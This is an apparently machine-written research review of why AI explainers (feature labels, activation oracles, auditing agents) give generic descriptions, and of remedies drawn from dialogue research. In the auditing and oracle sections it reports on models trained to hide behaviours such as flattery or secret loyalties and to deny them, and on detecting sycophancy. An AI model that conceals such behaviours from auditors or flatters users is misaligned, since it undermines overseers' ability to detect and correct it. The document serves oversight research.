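# Generic explanations when AI systems explain other AI systems for oversight

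## How language models explain other models, and what makes an explanation generic

Language models compute with long lists of numbers that people cannot read, so researchers have begun to use other language models to describe those numbers, and the behaviour they produce, in plain words. The model that writes the description is the explainer, and the model being described is the subject model. Explainers write fluently, and much of what they write is true, but a good deal of it would be just as true of many other cases, so readers learn little about the case being explained.

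Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues components of language models, labels one component of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained their own explainer, which described the same component as references to the Dart programming language, down to particular libraries and classes. They then had another model write texts to fit each description and measured how strongly the component reacted. Its reaction was 0 to a sentence about HTML buttons, which fits the website's label, and 135.54 to a sentence about Dart, well above the highest value in Neuronpedia's own records (80.589). They chose this example to show their method at its best, and they had trained the method on this kind of score, so the example doesn't show how often the gap is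 this wide.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-9B, each activation has 3,584 entries. It encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it.

The obvious way to make sense of this is to study neurons, the single units inside a layer, and to note what makes each one active. Many neurons seemed to resist the treatment. The most famous case, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition: a network with more concepts than neurons folds unrelated concepts into the same units. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that they train to pull the concepts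 apart again. An SAE turns an activation x into a much longer list f, and then rebuilds x from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's and b's are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Training rewards a reconstruction x̂ that is close to the original and penalises activity in f, so typically fewer than one entry in a hundred is active on a given input. Each entry of f is a feature, corresponding to one direction in the space of activations. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy examples. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" captures mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" captures misspelling. A single SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and most are less clear-cut than these.

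Some researchers now doubt that the field needed to move away from neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Returning to neurons would not remove the need for explainers, however. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argued for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and they had language model agents write the descriptions. The existing descriptions of neurons are also unreliable. For example, Shone and Dunlap show a neuron that adds the name "John" to a model's output, both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated description does not mention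 John.

### Three jobs for an explainer

The most common job is labelling features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools, described a typical procedure. The explainer receives short texts on which a feature is active, with marks around the most active tokens, and writes down what they have in common. Three of EleutherAI's sample texts have marks around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a person would guess that the feature responds to English idioms. In the basic version, the explainer is given only the texts, not the feature itself. Another language model then usually grades the label by using it to predict where the feature is active. The procedure is attractive because it is cheap. EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small early model, at $1,300 with an open model and $8,500 with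 a commercial one, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A more direct approach is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the oracle prompts containing placeholder tokens followed by a question in English, and added the subject model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions. They trained the oracle on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, or guessed the words just before or after a given point. One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Anthropic,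 whose staff took part in the work, warned that an oracle is itself a capable language model, so its answers may reflect its own understanding more than the subject model's.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains a model's activations without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together, one that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text and one that rebuilds the activation from the text alone. They used the pair in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of that model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA's text repeatedly described the user as really being a Russian speaker, even at points before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The auditors looked for a cause and found faulty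 training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A description of the model as "considering the user's background" would also have been true, but it would not have helped the auditors work out where to look.

The broadest task is to investigate a whole model. An auditing agent is a language model that does this by questioning a subject model, running tools on it and reporting what it finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to admit to it. The agent can always chat with the subject model, and in some runs it also has another tool. This may be an SAE or an activation oracle, in which case one explainer works from the output of another.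 After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must narrow its findings to ten predictions, and a separate language model decides whether any of them captures the true behaviour.

### Why oversight leans on explainers

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves, often with help from AI. Not all of these methods involve explanations. For instance, researchers at Anthropic have studied training on easy tasks as a way to steer a model towards truthful answers on tasks beyond human ability. But a supervisor who wants to look inside the system needs an explainer, if only because there are too many features to check by hand. Kim and colleagues note that studies that check features by hand often stop at around a hundred, and a single SAE has tens of thousands.

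This means the supervisor relies on the explainer's description of the model being supervised. Someone who searches a catalogue of features for deception will find only the features whose labels mention it. Kim and colleagues worry that language models both write the labels and grade them, with no correct answers to check against. Their remedy is software that picks out features worth a researcher's time, prompts the researcher to look for the pattern in the texts before reading any label, and extends the researcher's judgements to the remaining features.

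### What "generic" means

An explanation is generic if it would be equally true of many other features, activations or models. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle what a model was uncertain about while working on mathematics and logic puzzles. The oracle frequently replied that the model "is uncertain about its calculations", which fits most such problems. In one set of probes, a language model judge marked 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic.

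Hedging is separate from being generic. For a feature that is active on the month of May, the explanation "probably the month of May" is hedged but gives the reader something specific to check. "Temporal language" is confident but generic, because it would fit a feature for weekdays, deadlines or the past tense equally well.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) scores falsehood separately from vagueness, under the name hallucination. An explanation can be specific and still false. In one of the puzzles that Jakkli and colleagues used, about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens", but the puzzle had no hens. An explanation can also be true at one level of detail and false at another. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA of Fraser-Taliente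 and colleagues got the theme right but named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text never mentions.

A refusal such as "I cannot tell" gives the reader no more information than the emptiest generic answer, but the reader knows that it is empty and can try another tool. Refusals are sometimes hard to recognize. Another of the oracle's replies, "The assistant is not sure if it is missing any information", reads like a finding about the subject model's doubts, but it may only mean that the oracle found nothing to report.

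It can also be unclear whether a broad label is true. EleutherAI discuss a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" fits every text that activates the feature, but it fails as a prediction because "stop" in other contexts does not activate the feature. He and colleagues report a real case from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, where GPT-5 labelled a feature active on the word "Hates" in film titles as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". They treat the label as a hallucination because a sentence full of such verbs did not activate the feature. But "hates" is such a verb, so the label seems better described as true and far too broad. Researchers in different studies may therefore classify the same answer as different kinds of error.

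Breadth has a simple measure. Suppose that a reader knows only that a label belongs to one of N features, all equally likely. To single out the right one takes log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the field. A label that fits k of the features leaves log₂ k bits still to find, so it conveys the difference:

information = log₂ N − log₂ k = log₂(N/k) bits

If a label fits 500 of 1,000 features, it conveys 1 bit of information about which feature it describes. A label that fits only 4 conveys about 8 bits, and one that fits all 1,000 conveys none, even though it is true.

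By this measure, hedging a specific label also loses less information than replacing it with a vague one. Suppose that 4 of the 1,000 features concern May and 60 concern time in some way. "Temporal language", if certainly right, conveys log₂(1,000/60), or about 4.1 bits. "Probably the month of May", if it has an 80% chance of being right and the other 20% is spread evenly over the remaining features, still conveys about 5.7 bits. However, the formula doesn't account for whether a label is true, so a confident but false "month of March" would also score many bits, all of them misleading.

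How much an explanation conveys depends heavily on what the N cases are. "Coding syntax" rules out many features in a set drawn from all kinds of text, but hardly any in a set that is active on code. The same arithmetic works for whole models. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, each of the 14 behaviours belongs to 4 of the 56 models, so an agent that names the behaviour exactly conveys log₂(56/4), or about 3.8 bits. A report that the model "may not always be honest" could fit most of the 56 and would convey almost no information.

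### Three accounts of the cause

Researchers have proposed three reasons why explainers so often give broad descriptions. The first is that language models learn to produce probable text, and a description that fits almost anything is probable whatever the input. The second is that people or other models judge the explainer's answers later in training and penalize wrong details more than missing ones, so the explainer learns to leave details out. The third is that the texts or activations often do not support anything more specific, in which case the general description is the accurate one. Each reason implies a different remedy, and if the third is correct, there may be little to remedy. The concern for oversight is that people who know a model mainly through such descriptions may not be able to tell when something in it has gone wrong.

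## How often explanations of model internals are generic

There is no overall figure for how often explainers give generic descriptions. Researchers have counted them for activation oracles and for feature labels, but they used small samples and disagree about what to count.

### Vague answers from activation oracles

The most direct count comes from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published in March 2026. They tested the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 33 transcripts of Qwen reasoning about geometry, combinatorics, physics, logic and number theory. For each probe, they picked a few tokens in a transcript, gave the oracle Qwen's activations from the middle layer, and asked, for example, whether Qwen was uncertain about something or missing any information. Claude Opus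 then judged the answers across 77 probes and rated 49.4% of them vague or generic, the figure mentioned earlier. If each probe produced one answer, that is 38 out of 77, and chance alone could have moved the share by about 11 percentage points either way.

Other answers were similar to the stock reply that the model "is uncertain about its calculations". In one transcript, Qwen had just added two numbers and was about to check the sum by simulating a run of some Python code. The oracle answered that Qwen was uncertain about "the accuracy of its initial calculation" and was considering alternatives "such as verifying the calculation step-by-step". This is roughly true, but it would fit almost any sum that someone checks. In a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, Qwen had noticed that its working allowed more than one solution, though the puzzle implied only one. The oracle answered that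 Qwen was uncertain "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions", which indicates a problem but doesn't identify it as the extra solutions.

Jakkli and colleagues saw many vague answers however they phrased their questions, although broad questions may explain some of the vagueness. It is harder to know how far to trust the judge. Bauer and colleagues later built a benchmark for oracles that includes a score for vagueness, based on a language model's judgment of whether a description is concrete, specific to the problem and falsifiable. After an adjustment for chance, the original oracle scored 0.076, and even their improved one reached only 0.205. But in a blog post about the same work, Bauer and colleagues wrote that Claude "has terrible vibes for this" and that the score "might not be very useful". Both studies found that the original oracle is often vague,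 but neither study's number is precise.

Jakkli and colleagues ran a larger test of how often the oracle was informative. They collected about 2,300 points at which Qwen backtracked while reasoning about an arithmetic problem, choosing points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. Only about 10% of the oracle's answers gave the reason correctly and specifically. Removing the cases in which a language model could work out the reason from the preceding text left about 5%. The other answers include mistakes as well as vague answers, so these figures don't give the rate of generic answers. A language model that saw only the words at the probed position, without the activations, got none of 181 cases right, so the oracle did get some information from the activations.

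### Text inversion

Even a correct and specific answer may reveal little about the subject model. In about 600,000 of its million training examples, the oracle had to identify words before or after a given position in a document. It therefore became good at recovering nearby text from activations, and it can answer questions from that text without reading any deeper state. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. Suppose Qwen has just written about modular arithmetic and is about to backtrack. An oracle that has recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic" can answer that Qwen is uncertain about modular arithmetic, which may well be true, but anyone with the transcript could have guessed it.

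Other methods that read activations face the same problem. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two methods that predate activation oracles. Researchers had tested these methods by asking for facts about something in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B answer from the rebuilt text alone. Across six kinds of question, this copy did significantly worse than the stronger of the two methods on two, significantly better on one and about as well on the other three. Good scores on most of these questions are therefore no evidence that a method does more than recover the input text and answer from it, though the result doesn't prove that activation readers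 work this way.

Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the nearby words don't reveal whether a fact is missing. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version that lacks a necessary fact. In one pair, the complete problem says a swimming pool is 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the incomplete one gives only its floor area of 250 square metres. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from Qwen's transcripts. They recorded Qwen's activations on each fragment as it worked on the complete problem, then spliced the same fragment into its work on the incomplete problem and recorded them again. The model's state therefore differed between the two recordings even though the fragment was identical.

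The oracle reported missing information in 59% of cases when the problem was complete and in 57% when it was not. It gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, they would have agreed in only about 28. When Qwen wrote freely about the incomplete problem, the oracle reported missing information 78% of the time, which could reflect either Qwen's confusion or the words Qwen chose. The oracle named the missing fact in none of 54 attempts according to the body of the post, and in one according to its summary.

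This control assumes that Qwen's activations on a neutral fragment encode that a fact is missing, but Bauer and colleagues suspect that an oracle may be unable to extract this information. In that case, the oracle could not have told complete problems from incomplete ones, though it still had no reason to report missing information in most of the complete ones.

In a simpler test, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen arithmetic problems to answer without writing out any reasoning, and asked the oracle to predict each answer before Qwen gave it. The true answers included −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. For all four, the oracle replied "the number 10" to one version of the question. To another version, it replied "value of 12" for two of them and "value of 123456789" for a third. It repeated these numbers even for 1 + 1. Such answers are specific, but an answer given regardless of the problem conveys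 no information about it. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidate answers, but they did not check this.

They also edited Qwen's reasoning to change why it turned back, while keeping the probed words the same. In one transcript, Qwen had confirmed that 17 × 23 = 391 by using an algebraic identity, and they changed this to a check of only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the result "beyond the last digit". This matched the edit, but the words "units digit" came just before the probed words. The oracle's answer changed correctly for 8 of 15 such edits, and each time it repeated a keyword from just before the probed words. It was wrong on the other 7, mostly because it gave the same answer as before the edit.

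An oracle can also answer from information it learned in training. Jakkli and colleagues asked one whether Qwen was hiding information about subjects that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The oracle is a modified copy of Qwen, so it has the same information. It detected censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with Qwen's activations and in 7 of 9 without them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a version of their work for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include tasks that text inversion cannot solve and a run without activations.

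### What a stock answer can hide

The oracle can give a stock answer even when it has found something. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether it could detect sycophancy, meaning that Qwen changed its answer to suit the user, on ten transcripts in which a hint about the user's opinion had changed Qwen's answer and ten without a hint. They report an AUC of about 0.55 in the summary and 0.60 in the body. AUC is the chance that the oracle ranks a random sycophantic transcript above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

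Bauer and colleagues dispute this result. They found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the evidence. On a similar task, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" yielded an AUC of 0.83, so they contained information that the written answers had lost. The bias towards "No" may not explain the whole disagreement, since both groups report an AUC, and twenty transcripts are too few to settle it.

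Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, found the same kind of loss in open-ended answers. They asked four oracles to name the secret word that a subject model had learned to conceal. When they scored each of 20 candidate words instead of letting the oracle write freely, accuracy rose for all four oracles and more than doubled in the best case. They attribute the gain to generic words, such as "secret" itself, taking probability away from the true word in free text. Jakkli and colleagues had also seen better results from fixed options. Given four possible reasons why Qwen turned back, the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words, though the test had just 15 questions. Counting vague written answers may therefore understate what an oracle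 can detect.

### Features that share a label

A feature label is meant to pick out one feature among thousands, so researchers can measure how generic labels are by counting how many features share the same label. McCann (2026) did this in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* for 722 features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Two features collide if they have exactly the same label.

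The 722 features had only 235 different labels. Of the features, 593 (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other, and 40.3% shared one with at least nine others. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features across many layers of both models. To express this as information, McCann in effect averages the earlier measure, log₂(N/k), over all the features. If k_a is the number of features with label a, the average is:

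log₂ N − Σ_a (k_a/N) log₂ k_a = 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits

This is 70% of the maximum, which would require a different label for every feature. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader about as uncertain as if they had to choose among seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" conveys only log₂(722/101), or about 2.8 bits.

The main weakness is that people wrote these labels, not language models. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but did not test this. The sample is also lopsided, since 13 of the 15 most common labels concern whether something is singular or plural, and together they cover 307 of the 722 features. Labels in a more varied sample would probably collide less. McCann also doesn't explain why the total is 722, when 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, minus the one reported duplicate, should leave 746.

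Exact matching can undercount or overcount collisions. It treats "promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as different labels, although a reader could hardly tell them apart. It also counts features in different layers as collisions even when the model represents the same concept in each, so the shared label is appropriate. The labelers' notes describe some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra or in scientific writing, but a catalogue that keeps only the labels loses that information.

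### Labels written by language models

Machine-written labels are rarely identical. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) lists 113 features with labels from Neuronpedia, and 111 of the labels are different. The researchers chose these features for a study of how models grade summaries, so they are not a random sample. Still, the result is far from what McCann predicts for machine labels. But language models may vary their wording more than people do, so a fair comparison would have to look at meaning.

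He and colleagues made such a comparison with 2,000 features of Llama-3.1-8B. They took the 10% of feature pairs whose directions were least alike and calculated what share of them had labels among the 10% most similar in meaning, measured using a model that turns text into vectors. This share would be 10% if labels were unrelated to directions. It was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels, written by the small model GPT-4o-mini, which is worse than unrelated labels would do. It was 6.66% for labels written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. One pair with very different directions had the default labels "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development".

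Part of the problem thus depends on which model writes the label. But the measure only compares each pair of labels with the other pairs, so a set of uniformly broad labels could still score well. He and colleagues also averaged the similarity of labels for the dissimilar pairs. The average was 0.475 for the default labels and 0.406 for Claude's, a smaller gap than on the relative measure.

The size of an SAE can also affect how many features fit one label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features in a single SAE whose labels are all about coffee. The researchers concluded that the labels were unsuitable for telling the features apart, and suggested that one coffee feature had split into several because the SAE was large. Earlier work similarly found one San Francisco feature in an SAE with a million features and eleven in an SAE with 34 million. A label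 that identifies a single feature in a small SAE can therefore be generic in a larger one.

For many features, a specific and accurate label may not exist. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features of Gemma-3-27B by hand. For 155 of them (77.5%), the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. These figures measure whether labels are accurate, not how broad they are, and come from one layer of one model. But they complicate any count of generic labels, because an explainer that must label a feature without a pattern has to write something vague or false.

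### An early case: the strength of the signal

The oldest of these findings comes from *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, August 2024), which had Gemma 2B describe its own features without special training. The researchers asked the model for the meaning of the word "X", replaced the activation at "X" with the feature's direction multiplied by a chosen strength, and let the model complete the sentence.

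The model gave contradictory explanations when the strength was too low, and when it was too high, it gave descriptions that fit almost any word or phrase, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words". The best strength varied from feature to feature, so Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations for each feature and looked for signs of the good ones. One sign was the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer, which often dipped near the best strength and rose again as the explanations became generic.

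Later methods have largely dealt with this failure. Karvonen and colleagues scale each activation to match the oracle's own activations before adding it, and Bauer and colleagues found that doubling the strength of the added activation slightly improved a trained oracle. The 2024 result is still useful because it shows that a vague label doesn't prove the feature is vague. The explanation went from specific to generic while the feature stayed the same.

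### Why the figures do not combine

None of these numbers can be taken as a general rate. The main ones come from models ranging from Pythia, with 70 million parameters, to Qwen3-32B, all far less capable than the models that leading laboratories now audit. A more capable subject model may be harder to describe, but a more capable explainer may describe it better, so it is unclear whether the rate would rise or fall.

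The studies also use different criteria for specificity. "Plural nouns" is concrete and easy to prove wrong, so it would score well on the scale Bauer and colleagues use, yet it is the worst label in McCann's count. The oracle's "value of 12" would also pass as specific, although it appeared for unrelated problems. Meng and colleagues have a language model score labels from 1 to 5 for specificity and allow at most 2 for phrases like "sentence endings", a rule the other studies do not share.

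Tests that change the activations but keep the words the same avoid some of this trouble and show directly whether an explanation depends on the case it describes. Bauer and colleagues include one in their benchmark and consider it particularly promising. It would detect both the repeated "12" and the stock answer about calculations, but a person or model must still decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

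## The view that generic text comes from maximising likelihood

Researchers on dialogue systems ran into generic answers about a decade before anyone trained an activation oracle, and many blamed how they had trained their models. In 2015 they usually used a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that takes in one piece of text and produces another. Researchers had developed this design for translation, then trained it on millions of pairs of messages and replies. The resulting systems wrote fluent English but answered many messages with "I don't know".

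Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) gave the classic account of the problem in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. They trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and listed its most probable replies. For "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79, followed by "I'm fine". "Twenty-five" was much further down, at −1.64. In their tests on film dialogue, four stock sentences made up 32% of the replies. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contain "I don't know", so the model was using stock phrases more often than people do.

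### Why the most probable reply is often generic

Training by maximum likelihood adjusts a model so that the human reply T in each training pair becomes as probable as possible, given the message S. The system then looks for the single most probable reply to a new message:

T̂ = argmax_T log p(T|S)

People can reply to one message in many ways. Suppose that 4% of people answer "How old are you?" with "I don't know", and the other 96% give an age, spread evenly over 40 ages and two wordings for each. Each of those 80 specific replies then has a probability of 1.2%. If a model has learned these frequencies perfectly, its most likely reply is still "I don't know", although people are 24 times as likely to give an age. "I don't know" is also fairly probable after thousands of other messages, so the system produces it often. Li's later thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), also says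 that specific replies differ from one another more than dull ones do.

Wording alone can have this effect, even when there is only one right answer. Different wordings of the right answer split its probability, so a wrong answer with one common wording can be more probable than any of them. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021).

### Choosing replies by mutual information

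Li and colleagues proposed to choose the reply with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the message:

log [p(S,T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

This measures how much likelier a reply is after this message than in general. "I don't know" scores low because it is fairly likely after any message. "Twenty-five" is rare in general but much likelier after a question about age, so it scores high. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the penalty on common replies:

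log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

The score has a second form. By Bayes' rule, log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T), and substituting this gives:

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every reply, so it cannot affect the choice, which leaves:

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The term log p(S|T) measures how well the reply predicts the message. A reader couldn't guess the message from the reply "I don't know", but "Twenty-five" narrows it down a great deal. Setting λ to 0 gives plain likelihood, and setting it to 1 ranks replies only by how well they predict the message. A generic explanation would then rank as low as "I don't know".

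Li and colleagues called both forms maximum mutual information (MMI). They still trained their models by likelihood and used the new score only to choose replies. They searched for replies with beam search, extending the 200 most probable partial replies word by word.

The subtractive form can work directly within this search, but it penalises fluent sentences along with generic ones, so some replies were ungrammatical. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. The reversed form scores how well a reply predicts the message, which requires a complete reply. The system therefore first listed candidates by ordinary likelihood, then reranked them with the help of a second model trained to predict messages from replies. Both versions also included a term for the reply's length.

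| Data | Method | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Likelihood, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | MMI, subtractive form | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | MMI, reversed form | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film dialogue | Likelihood, beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film dialogue | MMI, subtractive form | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.0660 |
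| Film dialogue | MMI, reversed form | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a reply shares with human replies. Distinct-1 is the number of different words the system wrote, divided by the total number of words it wrote. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs, divided by the same total. Both forms of MMI score higher than plain likelihood on every measure.

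The row for greedy search is perhaps the best evidence for the diagnosis. Greedy search takes the most probable next word at each step and doesn't revise earlier choices, so it misses the most probable reply more often than beam search does. Yet its replies were more varied and slightly closer to what people had written, which suggests that the most probable reply is often not a good one.

The BLEU scores should be read with some caution. The Twitter test set favoured interesting human replies, which puts systems that give dull replies at a disadvantage. The scores for film dialogue are also uncertain, because *Teaching Machines to Converse* reports quite different scores for what appears to be the same comparison. It gives 7.16 for likelihood, 7.60 for the subtractive form of MMI and 8.26 for the reversed form. MMI scores higher than likelihood in both sets of results, but the better form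 of MMI differs between them.

Human judges also compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages. They preferred the reversed form to plain likelihood with beam search by an average of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14), and to greedy search by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer replies that were specific to the message, so the result shows that MMI made replies more specific but doesn't show that people like specific replies better. In a separate test, judges gave the reversed form 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but they did not rate the other systems.

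None of these metrics measures whether a reply is true. When asked its name, the system with the subtractive form answered "Blue!", "Peter" and "Tyler". This hardly matters for a chatbot, which has no real name, but an explainer that chose its words this way might replace vague descriptions with invented details.

### A worked example with feature labels

Suppose a feature activates on mentions of the month of May, and an explainer has seen some of the activating texts. The table gives made-up probabilities that the explainer writes each of three labels, with and without this evidence.

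| Label | p(label given evidence) | p(label) | Ratio | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Temporal language" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 2.0 |
| "Names of months" | 0.12 | 0.006 | 20 | 4.3 |
| "The month of May" | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 60 | 5.9 |

Ranking the labels by likelihood puts "temporal language" first and "the month of May" last, and ranking them by PMI reverses the order. The broad label is the most probable one given the texts, but it was already fairly probable before the explainer saw them.

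A larger weight λ favours narrower labels. With these numbers, "temporal language" scores highest if λ is below about 0.24, "names of months" if it is between about 0.24 and 0.56, and "the month of May" if it is above about 0.56. The formula gives no reason to prefer one value. Li and colleagues tuned theirs to raise BLEU, which requires human replies to compare against, but most features have no agreed correct label that could serve the same purpose.

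Full PMI can also overcorrect by favouring labels that are very improbable even given the evidence, because it measures only how much the evidence raises a label's probability. Suppose the explainer writes "the student protests of May 1968" with probability 0.001 when given the evidence and 0.00001 without it. The ratio is 100, so this label scores 6.6 bits, more than any of the other three, although the explainer would write it only once in a thousand attempts.

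The result also depends on what "without the evidence" means. *Surface Form Competition* compares an answer's probability given the full prompt with its probability given only a short piece of the prompt, often just the ending, which serves as an estimate of how likely the answer is in that domain. For a feature label, the equivalent is to give the explainer its instructions but no texts. Using the label's probability in ordinary English instead would reward phrases such as "tokens related to", which are rare in most writing but common in labels. Contrastive decoding and some methods for labelling neurons use similar subtractions.

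### Rival explanations from dialogue research

Several other researchers thought the root of the problem was the data, not the choice of the most probable reply. A message can have many good replies with different meanings, whereas a translation has to keep the meaning of the original. In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested whether this difference matters, using a translation system. They trained it on 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences, then again with some or all of the pairs shuffled so that the German no longer matched the English.

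The system's translations were 98.9% as long as human ones when the pairs were intact, 92.6% when three quarters were shuffled, and 74.0% when all were shuffled. The variety of words, measured as entropy, fell from 9.98 to 9.39 and then to 4.46. Replies from an ordinary dialogue system were 81.3% as long as human replies. Poorly matched data can therefore produce short and repetitive text without any other change. But most of the drop came with complete shuffling, when the English sentence gives no information about the German one, which is a more extreme condition than having several good replies to choose from.

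This explanation is compatible with the one about likelihood, because the spread of replies makes a generic one the most probable. But the two suggest different remedies. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019), Csáky, Purgai and Recski proposed removing the pairs of messages and replies that cause the problem. "What did you do today?" has many different replies in the data and "What color is the sky?" has few, and they argued that a model can only learn some average of the many. In their data, though, 60,000 of the 72,000 different messages occur with a single reply, so exact repeats of a message can explain only part of the problem. Messages that are worded differently but mean much the same may explain more of it.

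Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, tested this filter. They counted how often a model gave "I don't know" a higher probability than the human reply in its own training data. Their baseline model did so for 71.5% of messages, and filtering the data reduced this only to 62.1%. A thorough search for better training settings, with unfiltered data, reduced it to 4.7%. This counts against the view that maximising likelihood causes generic text, because the better model learned from the same data with much the same objective. However, its replies may not have improved much. Human judges rated them 2.7 out of 5 for interest, compared with 2.6 for the baseline and 4.0 for human replies.

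Models may also produce generic text because generic replies are frequent in the data. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, split the probability of a reply into two parts, the choice of words and their order. If a message has K good replies, the probability of choosing the words of any one of them is at most about 1/K, so words that many replies share have an advantage. Once the model has chosen the words, their order depends mostly on grammar and hardly at all on the message.

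Wu and colleagues also compared remedies, using six million pairs from Chinese social media. Annotators rated 27.0% of the ordinary model's replies as informative, and MMI raised this only to 28.2%. Wu and colleagues then changed the training to penalise the model unless the real reply was clearly more probable than replies drawn at random from the data, which raised the figure to 36.4%. They concluded that the fault lies in what the model learns rather than in how the system searches for a reply. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (2015), by Serban and colleagues, had already suggested one way learning might go wrong. Most of the tokens in their data were punctuation marks and pronouns, so these dominated training at the expense of words about the topic.

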